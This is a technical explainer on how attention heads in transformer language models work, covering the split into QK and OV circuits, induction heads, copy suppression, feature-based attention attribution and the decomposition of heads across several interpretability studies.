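Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, looked for induction heads in 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters. MLP layers made it too hard to identify the mechanism from the weights, so they defined induction heads by behaviour. On a repeated random sequence, the head must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token and raise that token's logit.

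"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" connected induction heads to in-context learning, which it measured as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with at least two layers, this gap grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of prediction error) early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models showed neither change.

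Olsson and colleagues found more direct evidence that keys are the bottleneck by altering the architecture. They let each head blend a token's key with the key of the token before it, which gave the head information it would otherwise need K-composition to get. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual.

Removing induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of their in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues did not remove heads from their full-scale models, so their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning there was correlational. In a 13-billion-parameter model, they found heads that passed the random-token test and also did something more abstract. One attended to the corresponding word in an earlier sentence in another language. Its copying score was only 0.20, compared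 with 0.89 for a head that copied literally, perhaps because later layers process its output further.

The same behaviour can come from different kinds of composition. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second mechanism that relies on position. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the residual stream. An earlier head attends to a previous copy of the current token, and its OV circuit copies that token's position vector to the current position. Through Q-composition, the induction head's query then reads this vector and shifts it forward by one position, so the head attends to the token after the earlier copy.

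### How complete is the simple account?

Causal scrubbing, a method from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tests an explanation of a model's behaviour. Researchers take the parts of the computation that are irrelevant according to the explanation, replace them with values from an unrelated text, and check whether the model still behaves the same. Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, used the method on a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. They scored only the predictions that followed tokens for which induction tends to help.

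Feeding an unrelated text to the two induction heads raised the prediction loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The researchers then measured how much of this gap each hypothesis recovered. The simple hypothesis, described above, was that queries and values come from token embeddings alone and keys come from the previous-token head alone.

| Path tested | Simple hypothesis | Most refined hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
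| Queries | 51% | 97% |
| Keys | 79% | 94% |
| Values | 90% | 97% |
| All together | 35% | 89% |

Much of the missing part was in the queries. Three first-layer heads attend mostly to copies of the current token. Since all copies have the same embedding, these heads act almost like extra embedding matrices for the current token, and the induction heads' queries use their output. The refined hypothesis includes these three heads and lets queries and keys depend on the last three tokens instead of one. It also allows for some irregularities in the previous-token head, such as often skipping quotation marks.

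So the simple account identifies the right path between heads but omits much of the information passed between them. Chan and colleagues were not very surprised by the 35%, and some researchers who had worked on the induction-heads paper had guessed similar figures. The 89% applies only to the selected tokens, and the recovered share was lower across all tokens.

### Induction when the current token is hidden

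Masked diffusion language models fill in hidden tokens in any order. Every hidden position contains the same mask token, so its embedding carries no information about which earlier passage to look for. Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, trained small attention-only diffusion models and found that the models use Q- and K-composition together to find the passage.

Some first-layer heads write the left-hand neighbour's identity at each position, and others write the right-hand neighbour's. A second-layer head then compares the neighbours of the hidden token with those of each visible token, and its OV circuit copies as before. The same first-layer head supplies both the query and the key, which is the fourth term in the expansion above, or $A_{\text{prev}} \otimes A_{\text{prev}} \otimes W$ for the left-hand neighbour. In the induction heads examined, this term added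 between 2.7 and 8.3 to the attention score, and every other term stayed below 2.4.

Catruna and Radoi also built prompts in which the left neighbour pointed to one answer and the right neighbour to another. The models gave the two answers nearly equal probability. Removing the head that writes the left neighbour shifted the prediction towards the right neighbour's answer, and removing the other head did the reverse. With only the left side visible, a two-layer diffusion model gained less from repetition than an ordinary model of the same design (2.23 against 3.46 nats). With both sides visible, it gained 4.39 nats. The models have no MLP layers and the tests use random tokens, so it is not yet clear whether large diffusion models work this way.

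### Indirect object identification

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced a circuit for an ordinary language task in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads as well as MLP layers. The model has to continue a text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the name that is not repeated. Across 100,000 examples, it gave the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) examines the same model's mistakes on this task.

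Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. To test whether an earlier head affects, say, a later head's query, they changed only that route, substituting the earlier head's output from a sentence with three unrelated names. If the gap between the logits of "Mary" and "John" shrank, the route mattered. The main route uses all three kinds of composition:

| Heads | Attend from | Attend to | What reads their output |
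|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | "went" | first "John" | keys of the induction heads |
| Induction | second "John" | "went" | values of the S-inhibition heads |
| Duplicate-token | second "John" | first "John" | values of the S-inhibition heads |
| S-inhibition | final "to" | second "John" | queries of the name movers |
| Name mover | final "to" | "Mary" | the logits |

The name movers have simple OV circuits. When one of them attends fully to a name, that name is among the five tokens it raises most strongly in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The information that makes them attend to "Mary" rather than "John" arrives through their queries. The four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "John") write a signal at the final position that lowers the name movers' attention to "John". When Wang and colleagues replaced this signal, attention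 shifted from "Mary" to the first "John".

The signal mostly carries a position rather than a name. Altering the position information in the outputs of the induction and duplicate-token heads caused at least 88% as much damage as replacing the S-inhibition heads' output. Changing the names but keeping the positions caused less than 8% as much. The induction heads here point to the first "John" rather than copying a next word, so identifying a head as an induction head isn't enough to tell what it does on a given task.

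The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. The two classes missing from the table are negative name movers, which lower the logit of the name they attend to, and backup name movers. With everything outside it neutralised, the circuit reached 87% of the model's logit gap between the names. That figure overstates how complete the explanation is. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers from the model, the gap fell by only 5%, because the backup name movers took over. They also found that removing the same set of heads from the circuit and from the full model could have effects that differed by as much as 87% of the original gap. They could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do, or what the MLP layers contribute.

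### Copy suppression

One of the negative name movers, L10H7 (head 7 in layer 10, counting from zero), has a more general function. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied it on ordinary web text in *Copy Suppression* and found that if earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared, the head attends to that token and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love" again, and lowering its logit raises the probability of "war".

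McDougall and colleagues checked each half of this against the weights. Because the first MLP layer transforms the embeddings substantially, they used its output, $\text{MLP}_0(W_E)$, in place of $W_E$. For the OV circuit they computed

$$W_U\, W_{OV}\, \text{MLP}_0(W_E),$$

in which each column gives the effect of attending to one token. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed tokens in its own column. On real text, in cases where the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed 78.24% of the time.

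The analysis of the QK circuit used each token's unembedding vector as the query, because the query has to represent a predicted token. For 95.72% of tokens, the matching token on the key side received the highest score. Because the head's query depends on what earlier layers predict, copy suppression is another case of Q-composition, though here the source can be any earlier component, not only a head.

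McDougall and colleagues then deleted everything the head does except copy suppression and measured how much of its effect on the model's predictions survived.

| What they restricted | Share of the head's effect preserved |
|---|---|
| Only what it writes (OV) | 81.1% |
| Only which tokens it draws on (QK) | 95.2% |
| Both | 76.9% |

The QK restriction kept the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and left the head's own attention weights on them unchanged. The result shows that the head's effect comes from predicted tokens, but the test didn't check whether the matrix analysis reproduces those weights, so it isn't enough to conclude that the QK half is almost fully explained. A stricter version, which limited the query to unembedding directions, preserved less of the head's effect.

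Copy suppression also helps explain why removing the name movers did so little damage. With no name mover to predict "Mary", the negative heads have nothing to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the model's recovery on that task to the negative heads.

### Persuasion as a change of attention

More recent work applies the QK/OV split to larger models. Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, gave models from four families (Llama 3, Qwen 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3) multiple-choice questions, with and without a passage arguing for a wrong answer. They studied questions on which the passage made the model switch to that answer. In each model, a few heads in the middle layers accounted for most of the switch. The strongest in Llama 3 was head 24 of layer 17.

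The head's OV circuit copies the option that the head attends to. Applying $W_{OV}$ to the average vector for an option's tokens gives almost exactly the direction that the head writes when the model picks that option, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. So the passage could change the answer by changing which option the head attends to. To test this, Sun and colleagues restored the head's attention pattern from the run without the passage and kept its values unchanged. The probability of the correct option rose by 42.10 percentage points on average, compared with 47.28 points when they restored the head's entire output. Most of the effect therefore comes from the attention pattern.

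They then looked for the simplest part of $W_{QK}$ that could account for the choice. They fitted two unit vectors, $u_q$ and $u_k$, so that a rank-one matrix reproduced the head's scores as closely as possible:

$$x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j \approx (u_q^T x_i)\,(u_q^T W_{QK}\, u_k)\,(u_k^T x_j).$$

The first two factors are the same for every option, and their product was positive on the prompts tested, so the ranking of the options depends on one number per option, $u_k^T x_j$. Increasing this component in one option's key made the models choose that option more often, while changes along random directions had negligible effects. Heads several layers earlier attend to keywords in the persuasive passage and change this component at the option tokens. The later head reads this change through its keys, which makes this another example of K-composition, here in models with MLP layers and billions of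 parameters.

Sun and colleagues also used this finding to train a small correction to the keys of these heads. It raised accuracy under persuasion by 12 to 41 percentage points, depending on the model, and preserved at least 95% of the answers that had been correct without the passage. The one-dimensional description is specific to this task, however. They fitted $u_q$ and $u_k$ to prompts where the head had to choose among four labelled options, and the full $W_{QK}$ handles many other interactions. They did not test whether persuasion works the same way when a model writes its answer freely.

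## What the split explains in deep models with nonlinear layers

McDougall and colleagues had to replace the embedding matrix with the output of the first MLP layer to interpret the weights of the copy-suppression head in GPT-2 small. That still gave them one vector per token in the vocabulary. But a head deep in a model takes as input vectors that depend on the whole text so far, so a table with one row per token can't list them all.

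MLP layers are the main obstacle to explaining deep models with the QK/OV split. If the residual stream has $d$ coordinates, an attention layer usually has about $4d^2$ weights and an MLP layer about $8d^2$, so MLP layers hold about two thirds of the weights outside the embeddings. An MLP layer's two weight matrices can't be multiplied into one because there is a nonlinear step between them.

Depth would be a problem even without MLP layers. The path expansion has 13 terms for one layer of 12 heads, and it would have $13^{12}$, or about 23 trillion, for an attention-only model with the 12 layers of GPT-2 small.

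The formulas for a single head's scores and output still hold in deep models with nonlinear layers, whatever produced the vectors the head reads, with the usual adjustments for normalisation and position. But those vectors no longer stand for tokens, so people need another set of meaningful directions to multiply the matrices by in order to interpret them. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chris Olah, who co-wrote the framework, revisits it in terms of features, which the team could not extract in 2021.

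### Scores as sums over pairs of features

A feature is a direction in activation space that stands for one interpretable property, such as "this is the name of an aunt or uncle". Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild a model's internal vectors from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few at a time. It writes a residual vector as

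$$x_i = \sum_a f_a(i)\, d_a + b + e_i,$$

where $d_a$ is the direction of feature $a$, $f_a(i)$ is how active it is at position $i$, $b$ is a constant and $e_i$ is the error. Kamath and colleagues substitute this into the attention score at both positions:

$$x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_{a,c} f_a(i)\, f_c(j)\; d_a^T W_{QK}\, d_c \;+\; \text{terms containing } b \text{ or } e.$$

This is called QK attribution. Each term corresponds to one feature at the destination and one at the source, and sorting the terms by size shows which pairs contributed most to the score. The number $d_a^T W_{QK}\, d_c$ depends only on the weights and the dictionary. It is the equivalent of an entry in the expanded QK circuit, with features in place of tokens.

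The method fills a gap in Anthropic's earlier attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another on a given prompt. Those graphs froze the attention patterns, as in the thought experiment of Elhage and colleagues, so they showed what moved between positions but gave no reason why a head attended where it did. Kamath and colleagues also record how much each head $h$ contributes to a link between a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$ in the next layer:

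$$f_s(j)\, f_t(i)\; A^h_{ij}\; d_t^T W^h_{OV}\, d_s.$$

With a dictionary trained for every layer, each link crosses at most one attention layer, so the trillions of paths never arise. However, the links through MLP layers are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied.

### Aunt Sally

Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". In the older graph, "Sally" features at the name's first occurrence feed the "Sally" logit. This explanation amounts to "the model copied the name because it attended to it".

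QK attribution shows that the heads that carry the name give higher scores to name tokens in general, and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. The preference for aunts and uncles requires other heads to have already moved the information that "Aunt" came before "Sally" to the "Sally" token. The scores of these other heads come mainly from "first name" features at the destination and "title preceding name" features at the source, which respond to words like "Aunt" and "Mr.". So both steps of induction are present, but the matching uses meanings as well as token identities. Kamath and colleagues left out position, which presumably matters when a text contains several titled names.

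One test of the explanation removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the first "Sally" token only where the chosen heads' QK circuits read them, leaving the values unchanged. The model stopped copying and predicted generic aunts' names instead, which is good evidence that these features direct the attention.

However, the intervention needed roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. Kamath and colleagues suspect that when one head stops attending to the name, heads in later layers start attending in its place. When they froze the attention patterns of the heads they were not steering, they needed to steer fewer than half as many heads.

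An attention score rarely comes from a single pair of features. Suppose a text names an aunt "Mary Sue" and stops at the second "Mary". A "Mary" feature at the destination interacts with a "token after Mary" feature at the source, and "name of aunt or uncle" features at the two positions also interact. The cross terms, between a feature from one pair and a feature from the other, are weak. The head must therefore be using at least two dimensions of $W_{QK}$ here, because in a rank-one matrix of interactions, two large diagonal entries would force large off-diagonal entries.

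### Yellow and red bananas

Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out the banana's color first and then compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

Kamath and colleagues traced "Yes" back to a feature for plausible properties of things, and "No" to a feature for discordant statements. Both features receive strong input from the "banana" token, and the features they draw on there don't differ in a way that would explain the opposite answers. But one set of heads, which they call concordance heads, carries the information in the yellow case, and another set, the discordance heads, carries it in the red case.

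The QK circuits explain the switch. A "yellow" feature at the destination and "banana" features at the source raise the concordance heads' scores and lower the discordance heads' scores. A "red" feature at the destination has the opposite effect. Each set's OV circuit then turns what it reads at "banana" into a signal for match or mismatch, depending on the set. The comparison of colour and fruit therefore happens in the attention scores, so a graph with frozen attention patterns would not show it.

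To test this, Kamath and colleagues strengthened a "red" feature and weakened a "yellow" one in the queries of both sets of heads. Attention shifted from the concordance heads to the discordance heads, and the answer flipped to "No". Scaling up the output of a single head could also flip it. The same heads seem to check sums. When the model is asked whether 18 + 5 = 23, the concordance heads attend more strongly to the 5. If the 5 is replaced with a 6, the discordance heads attend more strongly to the 6.

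Part of this can be seen in the weights without a dictionary of features. The eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ tend to be positive in the concordance heads and negative in the discordance heads. Positive eigenvalues similarly indicated matching in the induction heads of small models. Kamath and colleagues call their account preliminary and don't know exactly what the OV circuits use as input.

### What a score leaves unexplained

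QK attribution decomposes one attention score at a time, although an attention weight depends on the scores of all the competing positions. The terms for the other positions, including negative ones, are available, but someone has to inspect them by hand.

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, looked for rules made of feature pairs in GPT-2 small. Some are skip-trigrams with features in place of tokens. For example, a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" promotes "English". Others are "absence rules", in which a competing source, such as "Montreal", draws the attention and suppresses the output. They found absence rules for over a quarter of the first-layer features they examined. These rules are hard to notice from texts where the feature is active, because they keep the feature inactive. In later layers,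 the skip-trigram rules fit worse and needed more terms.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, measure effects on the attention weight itself. They split $W_{QK}$ into its singular directions, list the signal each earlier component writes along each direction, and remove the most influential signals one by one until the weight falls below a threshold. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the traced circuits averaged 85 components, down from 205 with an earlier version of the method that used a linear stand-in for the softmax. An automated test found a usable description for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small but only 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the largest model tested.

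Dictionary errors also limit what the split can explain. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, Kamath and colleagues found heads that attend to whichever option carries a "correct answer" feature. They could not fully trace how the model computes that feature, because the error terms obscured its inputs from other positions.

### Heads with several jobs

These analyses each assign a role to a head on one prompt or task. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku across a broad range of text, using a tool that combines attention patterns with QK attribution and a matching breakdown of the OV circuit.

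One head performs a loose form of induction on poetry. At the end of a line, it attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". Its QK circuit matches the sound at the end of the line with a feature for "newline after an 'ee' sound", whereas in literal induction it would match "gleam" with an earlier "gleam". The OV circuit works as it does in literal induction, turning "the current token is a newline" into "say a newline". Because only the QK matching is inexact, this is one of the clearest examples of the split found in a large model.

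Another head was already known for helping to measure the width of a line of text. Luger and colleagues found that it does three unrelated things:

- It attends from a line break to an earlier line break, which was the known behaviour.
- It attends between the two pieces of a year, as from "776" to "1" in 1776.
- It attends between the pieces of long words, as from "ability" to "interpret".

The head's queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for the three behaviours, so Luger and colleagues are fairly confident that the head is polysemantic. The behaviour with years looked simple, but it has a cut-off that neither the head's attention patterns nor the feature attributions had suggested. Although the tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 in the same way, the head attends strongly only up to 1986.

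A third head took longer to describe, because its attention on ordinary text looked like a jumble of places, people and team names. Luger and colleagues then wrote 185 sentences that list five cities as belonging to a country, though one of the cities is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own. This behavior can be traced to the head's weights. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities point in somewhat similar directions, with a mean cosine similarity of +0.17. After projection into the head's query and key spaces, that mean falls to −0.47, while the mean between countries and foreign cities is about zero.

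That result covers only part of what the head does, and many real examples don't clearly fit it. In one text about Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had written Zambian features at that "a", a case of K-composition that can't be seen from the tokens alone. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut the attention from 0.87 to 0.08.

### One behaviour in several heads

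Polysemantic neurons in MLP layers are usually a sign of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading them over overlapping sets of neurons. The same inference fails for attention heads because an OV circuit has a rank greater than one. A neuron always writes along one direction, so if it responds to both years and line breaks, later layers need other neurons to tell the two apart. A head can write information about years along one direction and about line breaks along another, and a later layer can read either one separately. Luger and colleagues have not determined whether the line-width head is also in superposition with other heads.

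Attention superposition proper would mean that one attention behaviour is spread over several heads. It is easy to produce on a small scale. A toy model in the Transformer Circuits Thread had five attention behaviours arranged over two heads. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues reported "significant evidence" for it in a real 18-layer transformer. They trained units that could each use a mixture of the layer's attention patterns, and compared them with units tied to a single head. At the same error, the single-head version usually needed two to four times as many active units. Yet in May 2026, Luger and colleagues, including Jermyn, wrote that they had no confirmed example in a real language model. The two statements are compatible because the better fit with mixed patterns suggests that behaviours are spread over several heads, but doesn't identify a particular behaviour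 that is.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, have a candidate. They trained a four-layer model with 67 million parameters and six heads per layer, then split its weight matrices into rank-one pieces called subcomponents. Their training procedure seeks pieces of which only a few matter on any given input, so that the rest can be removed in any combination without changing the output much. A query or key subcomponent reads one direction $v$ from the residual stream and writes a vector $u^h$ into each head $h$. The QK circuit of every head then becomes a sum over pairs:

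$$W^h_{QK} = \sum_{c,c'} v_c\,\big((u^h_c)^T u^h_{c'}\big)\,v_{c'}^T,$$

where $c$ runs over query subcomponents and $c'$ over key subcomponents. The reading directions are the same for all heads, and only the number in the middle changes from head to head. With rotary embeddings, that number also depends on the distance between the tokens.

In the second layer, one pair of query and key subcomponents dominates attention to recent tokens. Both subcomponents are active on more than 96% of tokens, and their interaction is strong at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones. The interaction is strongest in the layer's previous-token head but appears in several others. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing any other query subcomponent had no distinguishable effect on that attention.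 Because the query subcomponent also interacts with other key subcomponents, subtracting only this pair's contribution to the attention scores is a better test of the pair's role. This also destroyed the heads' attention to recent tokens.

The heads share this rule for where to attend but seem to move different information. Their OV circuits read from subspaces that overlap about as much as random subspaces, or slightly less. Bushnaq and colleagues call this weak evidence, and suggest that spreading the behaviour across heads lets the layer read more from the previous token than one head could.

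This is good evidence for a distributed behaviour, but Luger and colleagues asked for one that is hard to interpret in any single head and becomes clear only when several are viewed together. The previous-token head is recognisable from its own attention pattern. Bushnaq and colleagues don't claim superposition either. They use the word only for a layer that performs more computations than the number of heads it spreads them over, and they have not counted the computations here.

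Their decomposition is also imperfect. Keeping only the subcomponents it marks as important raises the model's loss from 2.71 to about 2.95, which the original model had reached after 11% of its training. The tests on the recent-token pair don't depend on the whole decomposition being right, but results from a four-layer model are weak evidence of how often large models do the same.

### Replacements for heads, and the problem of rank

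If heads are the wrong unit, something else has to take their place. The main proposals so far learn a large set of units for an attention layer, of which only a few are active on each token:

- Sparse autoencoders trained on the attention layer's output find the directions it writes, but they give no account of the attention patterns.
- The multi-token transcoders of Jermyn and colleagues give each unit a fixed mixture of the original heads' patterns, which shows where information comes from but still takes the patterns as given.
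- Low-rank sparse attention, from He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, learns new QK circuits, each shared by a group of units.

Zhengfu He and colleagues replaced the 12 heads in each layer of Pythia-160M with about 6,000 units that share 96 QK circuits. About a quarter of the units draw on more than one original head. One unit performs induction only for the word "you", and two original heads contribute to it almost equally. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* includes such units in attribution graphs for Qwen3-1.7B and shows the feature pairs that contribute to each unit's attention.

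All three methods give each unit a rank-one OV circuit, and Luger and colleagues object that this breaks up behaviours that belong together. An induction head copies whatever token it attends to, which takes many dimensions, so a rank-one method has to represent it as many separate units. The catalogue of He and colleagues contains separate induction units for last names, abbreviations, "ve" and Italian text. Each is easy to describe, but listing them separately obscures the possibility that one mechanism covers them all.

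The QK circuit is also hard to reduce to rank one. Accuracy fell considerably when He and colleagues gave their QK circuits fewer dimensions than the original heads had. Jermyn and colleagues could not reproduce attention patterns faithfully with a reasonable number of rank-one QK features. Luger and colleagues suspect that some behaviours are irreducibly high-rank. Their candidate is a head that copies whatever content the model has marked as relevant, such as the right option in a quiz or the next speaker in a dialogue, and matches a different set of features in each case.

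Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, measure how many dimensions a chosen property takes up. They collect queries $q$ and keys $k$ from a head, separate the pairs that match on the property from those that don't, and subtract the averages:

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[\,q k^T \mid \text{match}\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,q k^T \mid \text{no match}\,].$$

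If the two groups are otherwise alike, the remaining difference is due to the property. The rank of $\Delta C$ estimates the number of dimensions, and its singular vectors give the directions in query space and key space.

In Llama 3.1-8B, some heads pick out the items in a list that belong to a requested category. Lee and colleagues found that each of five categories, such as fruits and animals, took up a single dimension. They also used prompts that put objects in labelled boxes and then ask which box holds the jam. Matching by the object's place in the sequence took two or three dimensions, and matching by its identity took nine or ten. Swapping both the place and identity components between the keys of two boxes moved most of the attention from the right box to the wrong one, while swapping random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect.

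Ten dimensions is small compared with the 128 of a Llama head, so individual properties may be easier to isolate than whole heads. But the method finds only properties that someone thought to test, and part of the attention score in these heads remained unexplained. The dimension count also depends on a cut-off, set at 99% of the squared size of $\Delta C$. A change of basis inside the head can alter the singular values, even though it leaves $W_{QK}$ and the exact rank of $\Delta C$ unchanged.
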